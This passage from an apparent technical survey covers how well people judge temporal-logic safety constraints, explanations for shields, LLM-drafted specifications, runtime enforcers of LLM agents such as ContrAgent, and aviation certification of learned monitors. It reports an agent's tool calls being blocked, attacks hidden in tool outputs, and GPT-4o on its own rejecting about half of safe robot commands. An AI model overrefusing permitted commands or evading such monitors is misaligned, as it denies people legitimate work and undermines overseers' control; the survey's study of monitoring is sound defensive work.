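*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL that describes sequences of steps using statements that are true or false. G and F again mean "always" and "at some point", and X means "at the next step". The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and the audience did not notice, even though some of them knew the logic.

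A first round with 90 students produced the questions. Three later rounds tested 57 students in an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Task | Errors, 57 students | Errors, 29 researchers | Errors, 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

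People make fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. This is an advantage for learned formulas, because a learning algorithm writes them. Engineers who want to correct a learned formula still have to write one.

Some of the common mistakes would matter for a runtime constraint. Without a G in front, a formula such as "obstacle → brake" applies only to the first step. Readers often assumed the missing "always", so they might approve a constraint that has no effect after the first step. Others read G(red → (X not red and X X red)) as "the red light blinks forever". But the formula also allows a run in which the light never comes on, because it only restricts what happens after the light is red.

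People can also misread constraints written in plain English. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested how well people understand English sentence patterns that have exact formal meanings. The 36 participants in the analysis, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, decided whether 68 timing diagrams satisfied the requirements beside them. The 26 without training in the language answered 75% correctly and the ten with training 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience with formal logic predicted scores much better than training did (r = 0.65).

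For "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of answers were correct. For "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", only 47% recognised that the requirement is satisfied when R and S hold at the same moment. For patterns beginning "once R becomes satisfied", at most 17% answered correctly when R was already true at the start.

Henkel and colleagues consider their results favourable because they deliberately included many edge cases and people did well on the patterns most common in industry. In the 2025 study *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, people with no training in logic were good at reading and writing temporal-logic queries about a driving agent, although some ignored the constraints on the agent's path. So people can often tell what a simple formula allows, but an unsafe run that a safety constraint wrongly allows may well be an edge case.

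### Judging whether everything admitted is safe

Deciding whether a constraint is sound is harder than deciding whether one run satisfies a formula, because the reader has to consider every run the constraint admits instead of comparing a single run with the formula. Siu and colleagues tested the harder task with 62 people recruited from the general public and from formal-methods research groups.

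Each case showed a map of a capture-the-flag game and an STL constraint on the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the constraint would win. They could answer that the constraint was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. Each person judged 30 of the 60 cases. The constraint was presented as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

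On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would average 33%. Since half of the 60 constraints were valid, always answering "valid" would average 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy.

Participants judged constraints valid more often than not, even when the constraints allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

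Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples, a teaching method known as active learning. The 55 participants each judged ten constraints in a similar game, answering only "valid" or "invalid". A control group just read the constraints. Two other groups had to draw runs on the map before answering, either three winning runs for "valid" or one losing run for "invalid". In one of these groups, a program told participants whether each run satisfied the constraint.

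| Group | Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up and analysed four others separately, only 13 to 15 remained in each group. The data are therefore compatible both with no benefit from drawing runs with feedback and with a benefit of up to about 16 percentage points.

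Overall accuracy was 65%, but this does not mean that people did much better than in the earlier experiment, because guessing alone gave 50% instead of 33%, and the game and the constraints were different.

The runs that people drew help explain their mistakes. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the constraint, so many participants had misread it. But when a constraint was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They apparently understood it well enough to find winning runs, then assumed that every other run it allowed would win too. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught, and asking whether the constraint would let it.

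The two experiments gave different results on the bias towards approval. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid constraints. Siu and colleagues found signs of the bias in Greenman's data as well, where people were worse at recognising runs that did not match a formula.

Longer or more deeply nested constraints were not significantly harder to judge in either experiment. The constraints had 17 to 49 symbols in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second, so the results are weak evidence about much longer ones. Within this range, shortening alone is unlikely to make a constraint easy to check.

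### How much an approval is worth

Suppose 90% of the constraints a learning algorithm produces are sound, and a reader judges both sound and unsound ones with 65% accuracy. The reader correctly approves 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of all constraints and wrongly approves 0.1 × 0.35 = 3.5%. Of the approved constraints, 94% are sound, up from 90% before the review, but the reader has also rejected 35% of the sound ones.

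If readers' errors were independent, requiring three readers to approve each constraint would reduce the share of unsound constraints that pass from 35% to 4%, but all three would approve only 27% of the sound ones. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because readers share misconceptions.

Rejecting a constraint can be much more informative than approving it, because a single losing run proves that the constraint is unsound, no matter who finds that run. Readers can also notice that a constraint relies on an unsuitable variable, such as the number of black pixels. Neither game tested this ability, because the variables were positions on a map. Reading may therefore help engineers find faults in a learned constraint, but finding none is weak evidence that the constraint is sound.

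### Games and engineering practice

Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real validation work. Their participants were new to the task, and even experts in formal methods seldom check a formula by hand. Engineers would know their own system, have a sense of how often its constraints are wrong, and face worse consequences for a mistake than losing a small bonus. Some of these differences could improve accuracy, but the greater length of real rules could reduce it. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the study were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than in any real system.

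Engineers also have simulators and model checkers that search for counterexamples. Such a program could have answered the questions in both experiments, because the rules for winning were formal. Hurley and colleagues chose a formal goal so that every question would have a correct answer. They meant it to stand in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as looking out for nearby cyclists.

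When engineers have a formal safety requirement and an accurate model, they can therefore rely on a program to check whether a constraint meets the requirement. People still have to judge whether the requirement and the model are right. Neither experiment gave participants a program that searched for losing runs, so the results do not show how well engineers judge constraints with that kind of help.

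Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could use STL's robustness values to find runs that only just satisfy a constraint, then show people these edge cases. For the formula G(d > 5 and d < 15), a program might show an engineer a run in which the gap d shrinks to 5.1 m. The engineer would then only have to decide whether that run is acceptable.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a learning method on such decisions. They argue that non-experts cannot be expected to judge whether a formula captures what they want. Their algorithm works as follows:

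1. List all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the runs the user has labelled so far.
2. Pick two of them and generate a run that satisfies one but not the other.
3. Ask the user whether this run is acceptable.
4. Discard every formula that disagrees with the answer, and repeat until all the remaining formulas are equivalent.

In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up the next. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follows every pickup at some point, while another also forbids a second pickup before that delivery. The algorithm generates the run "pickup, pickup, delivery". When the user rejects it, the algorithm eliminates the first formula. The algorithm found the right formula after 16 labels with a hint that a delivery should follow a pickup, and after 20 without it.

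In tests on 36 formulas, the algorithm identified every one when it compared all the candidates. After the first ten labels, it needed fewer than seven more on average. However, the labels came from a program that knew the right formula, not from a user. Because each label eliminates every formula that disagrees with it, one wrong label eliminates the right formula. A person who labels 95% of runs correctly has a 56% chance of making at least one mistake in 16 labels.

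### Explaining why an enforcer intervened

An operator may only need to know why the enforcer blocked a particular action. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generate such explanations for shields in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A shield is typically a large table of the actions allowed in each state. In their simulation of a three-lane motorway with variable speed, the table had 232,216 entries.

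The shield uses a model of the system to calculate the risk that action a in state s leads to a safety violation within h steps:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1).

The sum covers all possible next states s′, and the risk from each of them assumes that the system takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield normally blocks an action if its risk exceeds a limit ε. Rieder and colleagues explain its decisions in up to three stages:

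1. A decision tree classifies the current state. In a safe state every action is within the limit, in a critical state only some actions are, and in a dangerous state none are. In an unsafe state the violation has already happened.
2. Another tree shows which actions the shield allows in states of this kind, and on what conditions.
3. For a blocked action, a diagram shows likely sequences of events that lead to a violation even if the system takes the safest actions afterwards.

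In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, so they are 4 m apart. The state is critical because this distance is between 3 and 10 m, and the shield allows only braking because it is below 5 m. If the vehicle held its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

A person can check this last explanation against the model one step at a time. This is easier than the task in the capture-the-flag experiments, because a few runs can show that an action is too risky but not that a constraint is sound. The explanation does not justify the risk limit itself. In a simulation of a slippery frozen lake, for example, an operator can see that the shield blocked a move north because the risk of falling into a hole was 8% and the limit was 7.5%, but not why the limit should be 7.5%.

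The trees are far smaller than the tables they explain. For the three-lane motorway, a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the tree that classified states had 57 and the trees for actions averaged 45. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) similarly rates explanations of why a shield cannot exist by their length and by how far they depend on what the environment does. The experiments with STL give little support for measuring length instead of testing people.

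Studies have had people try enforcers in person, but have mostly collected their ratings. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) had 83 people drive a racing car in a simulator. One group had a learned safety filter that took over completely at the last moment, another had a filter that made smaller corrections earlier, and a third had no filter. Participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance.

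The gentler filter intervened more often (30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter), but it changed drivers' commands less, and drivers felt more in control with it. Drivers with the last-moment filter rated it significantly less predictable than drivers without a filter rated their "AI Assistant". Oh and colleagues mention no significant difference in whether the assistant's actions made sense to drivers. Since one group was rating an assistant that did not exist, these ratings probably reflect how the drive felt more than how well people understood the filter.

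*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) also measured what people did with explanations, in this case of security warnings in program code. Participants preferred a redesigned set of explanations and proposed correct repairs about twice as often with them. Their verdicts on the warnings did not become more accurate, but the researchers consider this result uninformative because each participant had time for only two or three warnings.

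Asking people to predict behaviour is a stricter test of understanding than asking for ratings. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watch a robot and then predict what it will do in a new environment. Researchers could run a similar experiment with an enforcer by asking engineers which actions it will block next. They could also include some mistaken interventions, each with a plausible explanation, and count how many the engineers notice.

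## Constraints drafted by language models

Students in Greenman and colleagues' experiments got 47% of their formulas wrong when they translated English into temporal logic. Engineers may therefore prefer to state a constraint in English and let a language model draft the formula. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for an assistant that operates equipment in a car. One policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close every window that is more than 20% open. The language model converts this into a rule with a trigger, a condition and an action. If the four windows are open by 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the rule requires the assistant to close the first two.

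Language models can also draft constraints from inputs other than written requirements. For a robot, the input can be a description of the room and the people in it. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to draft rules for software agents from descriptions of their tools. The model then revises the rules, using records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict and records of failures under attack to find missing ones.

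A constraint fitted to recorded runs summarises what happened in them, and engineers can test it on further runs. A constraint that a language model drafts from a text can forbid something that no recording contains, such as driving under a standing desk, but there may be no labelled runs to test it on. The language model also has to fill gaps in the text. For example, "Move slowly near the sofa" gives no speed, so the language model has to set one without any measurement to support it.

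### Propose, verify, refine

Zheng and colleagues recommend a loop that separates drafting from acceptance:

1. A language model proposes a formula, a monitor or a safety constraint.
2. An independent tool checks the proposal against a stated condition. The tool may be a type checker, an SMT solver, a model checker or a proof assistant.
3. If the check succeeds, it produces evidence that anyone can check again without the language model.
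4. If the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample, a type error or an unproved step, and the language model uses this to make its next proposal.

Suppose the condition is that a car never hits a stationary obstacle, with a brake delay τ of 0.5 s and a deceleration b of 6 m/s². The language model proposes d ≥ v²/(2b) for distance d and speed v, which omits the delay. At 20 m/s this requires 33.3 m, so a solver can return the state "20 m/s, 34 m" as a counterexample. From that state, the car covers 10 m before the brakes take effect and hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s. The language model adds the term vτ, and the solver finds no further counterexample.

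The loop works like counterexample-guided training of barrier functions, with a language model as the learner. The language model is outside the trusted base because the argument for the accepted constraint depends only on the stated condition, the equations of motion and the solver. Zheng and colleagues compare this to translation validation, in which engineers check each output of a translation program against its source instead of proving the whole program correct. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments with the loop.

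In the car example, the requirement was already formal. If engineers have only an English sentence, the tool has no formal requirement to compare the draft with, so it can examine only the draft itself.

### One misplaced bracket

Take the sentence "Once the camera fails, the car must stay below 5 m/s until a technician resets it." Let *fail* be true whenever the camera reports a fault, *slow* whenever the car is below 5 m/s, and *reset* at the moment of the reset. The operator W, or "weak until", requires its first condition to hold until the second becomes true, or forever if it never does. The intended formula is

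G(fail → (slow W reset)).

A language model might instead write

G((fail → slow) W reset).

The second formula limits the speed only while the camera is reporting a fault. Suppose the camera reports a fault for one step while the car is moving at 3 m/s. The fault then clears, and the car accelerates to 15 m/s without a reset. The intended formula forbids this run, but the draft allows it.

A typical consistency check tests whether the formula is grammatical, whether some run satisfies it, and whether some run violates it. The draft passes all three tests. A car that never exceeds 5 m/s satisfies it, and a car that drives at 15 m/s during a fault without a reset violates it.

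Translating the formula back into English may not reveal the error either. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses an intermediate language that spells out each logical operator in words. Unless that language keeps the brackets, the correct and incorrect formulas both become "always, if fail, then slow weakly until reset". A program that tests whether two formulas are equivalent would find the difference, but it needs the correct formula to compare against.

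### How often valid drafts are wrong

Quansah and Bonnah could compare their system's formulas with reference translations, which came with their collection of more than 200,000 requirements. On held-out requirements, 86% of the formulas passed the three consistency checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. About two thirds of the formulas that passed were therefore wrong. The checks caught 28% of all errors. In a sample of 100 errors that the checks missed, 41 were errors of scope, like the misplaced bracket, and 28 came from confusing similar operators, such as the weak and strong forms of "until".

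Their system used a small language model with three billion parameters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, did worse, getting about 15% of formulas right after seeing five examples. Newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but the consistency checks would still miss this kind.

Translation accuracy also depends on the requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) collected 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems, and GPT-4o translated 49 of them correctly without examples in its prompt. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classified the errors in its failed translations. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened in 32 cases. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true while the system violated the requirement, so a runtime constraint based on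 it would be unsound.

### Templates for robots

A language model can make fewer kinds of mistakes if it only fills in a template. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) had GPT-4o turn instructions to a mobile robot into a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. They tried 12 instructions five times each, and GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulation, the robot then obeyed the instructions in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the type of constraint. These results are good, but the tests used only a few short instructions, perfect knowledge of the robot's position and noise-free sensors.

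In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find hazards but have people write the constraints. Their system, SafeGate, gives the model the command, the scene, the robot's abilities and what is known about the user. The model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences such as an object left where someone may trip over it. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template, which lists conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and reasons to abort. If no template fits, the robot must wait until someone adds one. A solver checks the robot's plan against the conditions, and a monitor checks them again during execution.

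On a benchmark with 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands, SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 77 of the safe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check commands against constraints, accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o on its own accepted no unsafe commands, but only 43 of the safe ones. Accepting none of 100 unsafe commands is compatible with a true rate of unsafe acceptances of up to about 3%. The same team supplied both the templates and the benchmark. The benchmark tested only the decision to accept a command. For the runtime conditions, Obi and colleagues report qualitative results from a real robot.

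### Repairing a driving rule

In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) use a language model and recorded runs to refine a rule that an evolutionary algorithm had inferred for lane keeping in a driving simulator. The rule's verdict disagreed with the outcome in 27 of 198 runs. For each disagreement, they search for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the outcome match the verdict. The language model receives the rule, the original and changed inputs, and a grammar, and proposes an edit. The edit must reduce the number of disagreements without contradicting other rules.

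All eight language models tested eliminated the disagreements between the rules and the runs, but Gaaloul and colleagues did not test the new rules on other runs. Experts then judged whether each condition in the new rules was consistent with the operational design domain and the available data. The share of valid conditions ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the language model. One kind of edit changed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8", although nothing in the domain description supported the upper limit.

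The paper's own example of the method has a more serious problem. A rule predicts safe driving when the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. A run at 4.2 units fails and one at 4.0 passes, so the language model lowers the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs, but it still classifies following closely as safe.

### ContrAgent

Language models also control software agents, which act by calling tools, for example to issue a refund or send an email. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks these calls against assume-guarantee contracts. An assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. At each point in a session, a contract has one of three verdicts:

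- **IDLE:** The assumption has failed permanently, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- **FAIL:** The agent has broken the guarantee in a way that no later action can repair, and the assumption has not failed permanently.
- **ACTIVE:** Neither has happened, though the agent may still have something left to do.

In the paper's example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and limits the refund to $42. After the approval arrives, the agent proposes a refund of $50. The monitor detects that the amount exceeds the limit, so the verdict becomes FAIL and the enforcer blocks the call before any money moves. The agent receives a short explanation and can try again.

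Another contract might require the agent to send a confirmation after each refund. While the confirmation is missing, the verdict stays ACTIVE, because the agent could still send it. The verdict becomes FAIL only if the session ends without one. ContrAgent can remind the agent, but it can't prevent this violation by blocking a call.

In ContrAgent, a language model helps draft the contracts by translating policy documents or other requirements into formulas with placeholders, but no language model takes part in these verdicts. A fixed program replaces the placeholders with tests from a list, such as "the agent calls this tool" or "this amount is at most c". ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for human review and uses solvers to look for contracts that are impossible to satisfy or conflict with each other.

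Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The table gives averages over the domains.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 91% | 32% | – |
| Policy in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
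| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker agent, the policy in the instructions blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, ContrAgent also cut the success rate of attacks hidden in tool outputs from 47.7% to 11.1%, with almost no loss of completed tasks. Contracts mined from the attacks reduced the rate to 0.8%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on those same attacks.

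Contracts protect only against violations that someone thought to cover. In 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the customer-service benchmark, the contracts detected about 75% of the violations. Correcting every error in the most influential test raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the missed violations had no contract that covered them. The pattern was similar in another system, in which a language model wrote rules for robots. *NOMOS* (2026) cites a precision of 96% but a recall of 71% for those rules.

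The experiments used contracts that people had inspected. The results show that ContrAgent enforces reviewed contracts well, but they do not show how many of the language model's drafts were wrong before review. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic drafting to future work.

### Whether it is the right requirement

Once a solver has proved that a drafted constraint meets a formal requirement, the draft deserves as much trust as a handwritten constraint that passed the same check. But if a language model also writes the requirement, the requirement itself may be wrong. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy, such as a rule about where refunds may go, into a formal specification. The model then writes a program that checks the agent's actions, along with a proof that the program meets the specification. If the specification misstates the refund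 rule, the program enforces the wrong rule even though the proof is valid.

*interwhen* therefore has a person compare the specification with the policy. This is less work than inspecting the whole program, but it depends on people noticing misstatements in formal text, which they often fail to do. Engineers could also ask for several drafts and have someone judge a run on which two drafts differ, as in Roy and Huang's method. For the failed camera, that could be the run in which the car accelerates to 15 m/s before the reset. But this comparison will not reveal an error that all the drafts share.

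Sometimes the English is ambiguous, so there is no single correct formula. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences and asked for their possible meanings. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a legitimate reading. Someone still has to decide which reading the author intended.

Even a perfect translation can leave out a danger that the text never mentions. Obi and colleagues give the example of the command "bring the bottle to the person", which breaks no stated constraint, although the bottle might contain something harmful. In their simulation, SELP accepted all ten commands that lacked such safety-critical information. SafeGate blocked them because it checks for missing information as well as broken rules. A reviewer needs to know which text a constraint came from and what its drafter assumed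 to find such a gap later. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend that each generated specification keep a record of its origin, its assumptions and the checks it has passed.

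## What certifiers ask of a learned constraint

Certifiers also need to know where a constraint came from and which checks it has passed. Those at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide whether an applicant's evidence shows that a system meets the rules, and seldom prove for themselves that it is safe. Aviation's certification procedures are among the strictest, so the difficulties that learned constraints cause are easy to see there.

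### From requirement to code

The amount of evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do. Aviation uses development assurance levels, which run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B and C to D, where its effects would be minor. For conventional software, the evidence forms a chain:

1. A safety assessment identifies the hazards and leads to written requirements.
2. Developers trace every piece of code back to a requirement.
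3. They derive tests from the requirements and show that the code passes them.
4. They measure how much of the code these tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for.

In many industries, developers also write a safety case, an argument that breaks the claim "the system is safe enough" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the FAA and EASA accept, covers steps 2 to 4. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) summarises its aim as showing that software implements its requirements and nothing else. The braking constraint fits this aim well, since the formula is the requirement and a few lines of code implement it. Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that skips the check whenever the speed reading is exactly 99 m/s. Tests derived from the formula would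 probably never use that value, so the coverage measurement would expose the lines that the tests never ran.

People cannot interpret a neural network's weights, which makes it hard to trace them to requirements, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test of a network that decides when to brake can reach 100% coverage without showing how the network behaves in snow. DO-178C therefore applies only to traditional flight software, as He and Schumann (2024) note in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*.

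With a short learned formula, traceability fails at a higher level, between the requirement and its purpose. Developers could easily implement the mined rule that an image must contain fewer than 38 black pixels, trace each line of code to it and test it. The software could meet every objective of DO-178C. But the rule is meant to keep a car at a safe distance, and no calculation derives the 38-pixel limit from that purpose. A certifier would have to ask why the requirement is right, which DO-178C leaves to the safety assessment.

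An independent proof can supply the missing reason. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI tools. A tool may not need qualification, the formal approval of a development tool, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs a level of qualification that matches the risk. On this principle, the solver that accepts a barrier function would need qualification, but the learner that proposes the function might not.

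### The main texts in late 2026

EASA has published guidance on machine learning but no final rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which may operate with no human user present. EASA also proposed its first AI regulation, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September. The proposal covers only AI that assists or cooperates with people, so it would not cover a learned enforcer that stops an uncrewed aircraft on its own. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

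Under EASA's guidance, an applicant who finds too little evidence about a component's learning process, or too little explanation of its behaviour, must add measures that reduce the remaining risk, such as a runtime monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers train them offline on labelled examples. These limits apply to learned components in general, so a learned monitor would presumably have to meet them. A monitor that is the only protection against a catastrophic failure normally needs level A, which would rule out a learned one for now.

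The planned international standard, which the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, has similar limits. Its first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples, do not change in operation and need no more than level C. It would therefore exclude a switch trained by reinforcement learning, like the one by Miller and colleagues. EUROCAE plans a separate report on that technique for June 2027. The two organisations' 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

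The draft treats a learned model and its data processing as one unit, the machine learning constituent. The unit needs its own operational design domain, which also guides the choice of training data, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains for EASA's guidance. Engineers could therefore rely on a learned constraint only within its domain, and something would have to detect when the system leaves that domain.

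Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model and wants more evidence about the finished model. The FAA expects measurements of properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For a learned braking constraint, a sensitivity test might show that the verdict is "brake" at a measured distance of 43.3 m, "safe" at 43.4 m, and "brake" again at 43.5 m. At constant speed, a correct constraint would never switch from "safe" back to "brake" as the distance increases.

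Until the standard is finished, the FAA agrees on evidence case by case. One case is a neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow them. The network is a level D function. Collins had to describe the network's operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA relaxed no requirements even though the network was only a small part of the software. The network can be compared with the existing algorithm it replaces, which needs far more computation. A learned constraint that imitates a slow calculation of the safe set could be compared with that calculation, but a constraint mined from recorded crashes would have no such reference.

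ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers runtime assurance and offers monitoring as an alternative to full assurance at design time. Its worked examples include an autopilot that uses machine learning. The monitor and the other protective parts must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment assigns to them. He and Schumann describe the monitor in the 2017 edition as traditional software that engineers certify separately. The monitor thus guards the learned component and is not itself learned. A learned monitor would need evidence that it meets its assigned level, and aviation has no agreed way to produce that evidence for levels A and B.

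Two standards from outside aviation are less prescriptive. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case but does not dictate which technology to use. A developer may use a learned monitor if the safety case justifies it, and must track indicators that would show when a claim in that case no longer holds. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for several groups, including certifiers and accident investigators. Engineers can use these levels to specify how much information each group should receive about a monitor, learned or not, but a high level does not guarantee that the constraint is sound.

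### Learned conditions in a NASA monitor

Researchers at NASA and Boeing have shown how learned limits can enter a conventional monitor. Like TaxiNet, their system uses a neural network to guide a taxiing aircraft by camera. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used a statistical tool called SYSAI to learn when this system works:

1. SYSAI chooses the conditions for a run, such as the starting position, the heading and the time of day.
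2. A flight simulator carries out the run and returns the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline.
3. SYSAI updates a set of regression trees that predict this distance for conditions it has not tried.
4. It chooses the next conditions near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where another run is most informative.
5. Engineers turn the boundary into thresholds or simple shapes, such as an ellipse, and write these into conditions for R2U2, a monitor that evaluates temporal-logic formulas during operation.

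A run down the whole runway takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete at most 480 a day. Choosing informative runs therefore saves a lot of time.

He and colleagues first varied the starting position and heading at 9 a.m. in clear weather. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. Runs that started to the left of the line succeeded more often. Such data can show how often the aircraft stays within 40 feet, but whether 40 feet is safe depends on the width of the runway and the aircraft, so someone still has to supply the requirement.

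He and Schumann later extended the monitor to choose among two neural networks and a fallback. The table lists some of its learned conditions.

| What the simulations showed | Condition in the monitor |
|---|---|
| From some starting positions and headings, the aircraft strays more than 40 feet | The start must lie inside a learned region |
| The system fails more often early and late in the day | Operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |
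| Network 1 is less accurate to the left of the centreline, network 2 far to the right | Use network 2 on the left and network 1 far to the right |
| Dirt on certain parts of the lens disrupts network 1 more than network 2 | Switch to network 2 if dirt appears there |

R2U2 evaluates these conditions with ordinary code, which developers can test and trace to the conditions. The learning affects only the numbers and shapes, so the certifier has to ask where those came from. The time limit shows why this matters. The 2022 paper found that the success rate was satisfactory only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. The 2024 paper states that performance drops after 2 p.m., but its rule allows operation until 2:30. The paper doesn't explain the extra half hour, though there may be a good reason for it. A reader can spot the mismatch because the rule is a plain statement about time.

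The time limit is easy to explain. The developers trained the network on images from 9 a.m., and the aircraft's afternoon shadow causes errors, as it did with TaxiNet. The sensitive areas of the lens are harder to explain. One lies near the horizon and another near the front wheel, where He and colleagues suspect the network looks for the centreline. They add that these areas depend strongly on the network's training. If developers retrain the network, they must repeat the analysis, even though the monitor's code has not changed.

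A conventional algorithm locates the dirt, and the monitor compares its position with the learned map of sensitive areas. The monitor then adds up the risk and checks that the obstruction persists before it acts. Using the map makes the monitor more permissive than a rule that rejects all dirt. However, switching to network 2 is safe only if the simulations accurately predicted how well that network copes with dirt.

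Some conditions also use the network's own output. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is far to the right and keeps pointing right for longer than, say, ten seconds. If the network's output wrongly places the aircraft in the centre, this alarm won't go off. He and Schumann add GPS data to improve the monitor, though they don't treat these measurements as verified. Neither paper reports how many runs the finished monitor saved or how many it interrupted needlessly, so the evidence supports the method of finding limits more than the monitor's effectiveness.

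### Conventional monitors for a learned taxiing system

Collins Aerospace guarded a similar taxiing network with limits that engineers wrote. It worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and used a taxiing platform from Boeing. Cofer describes two safety aims, which are to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft can be a hazard.

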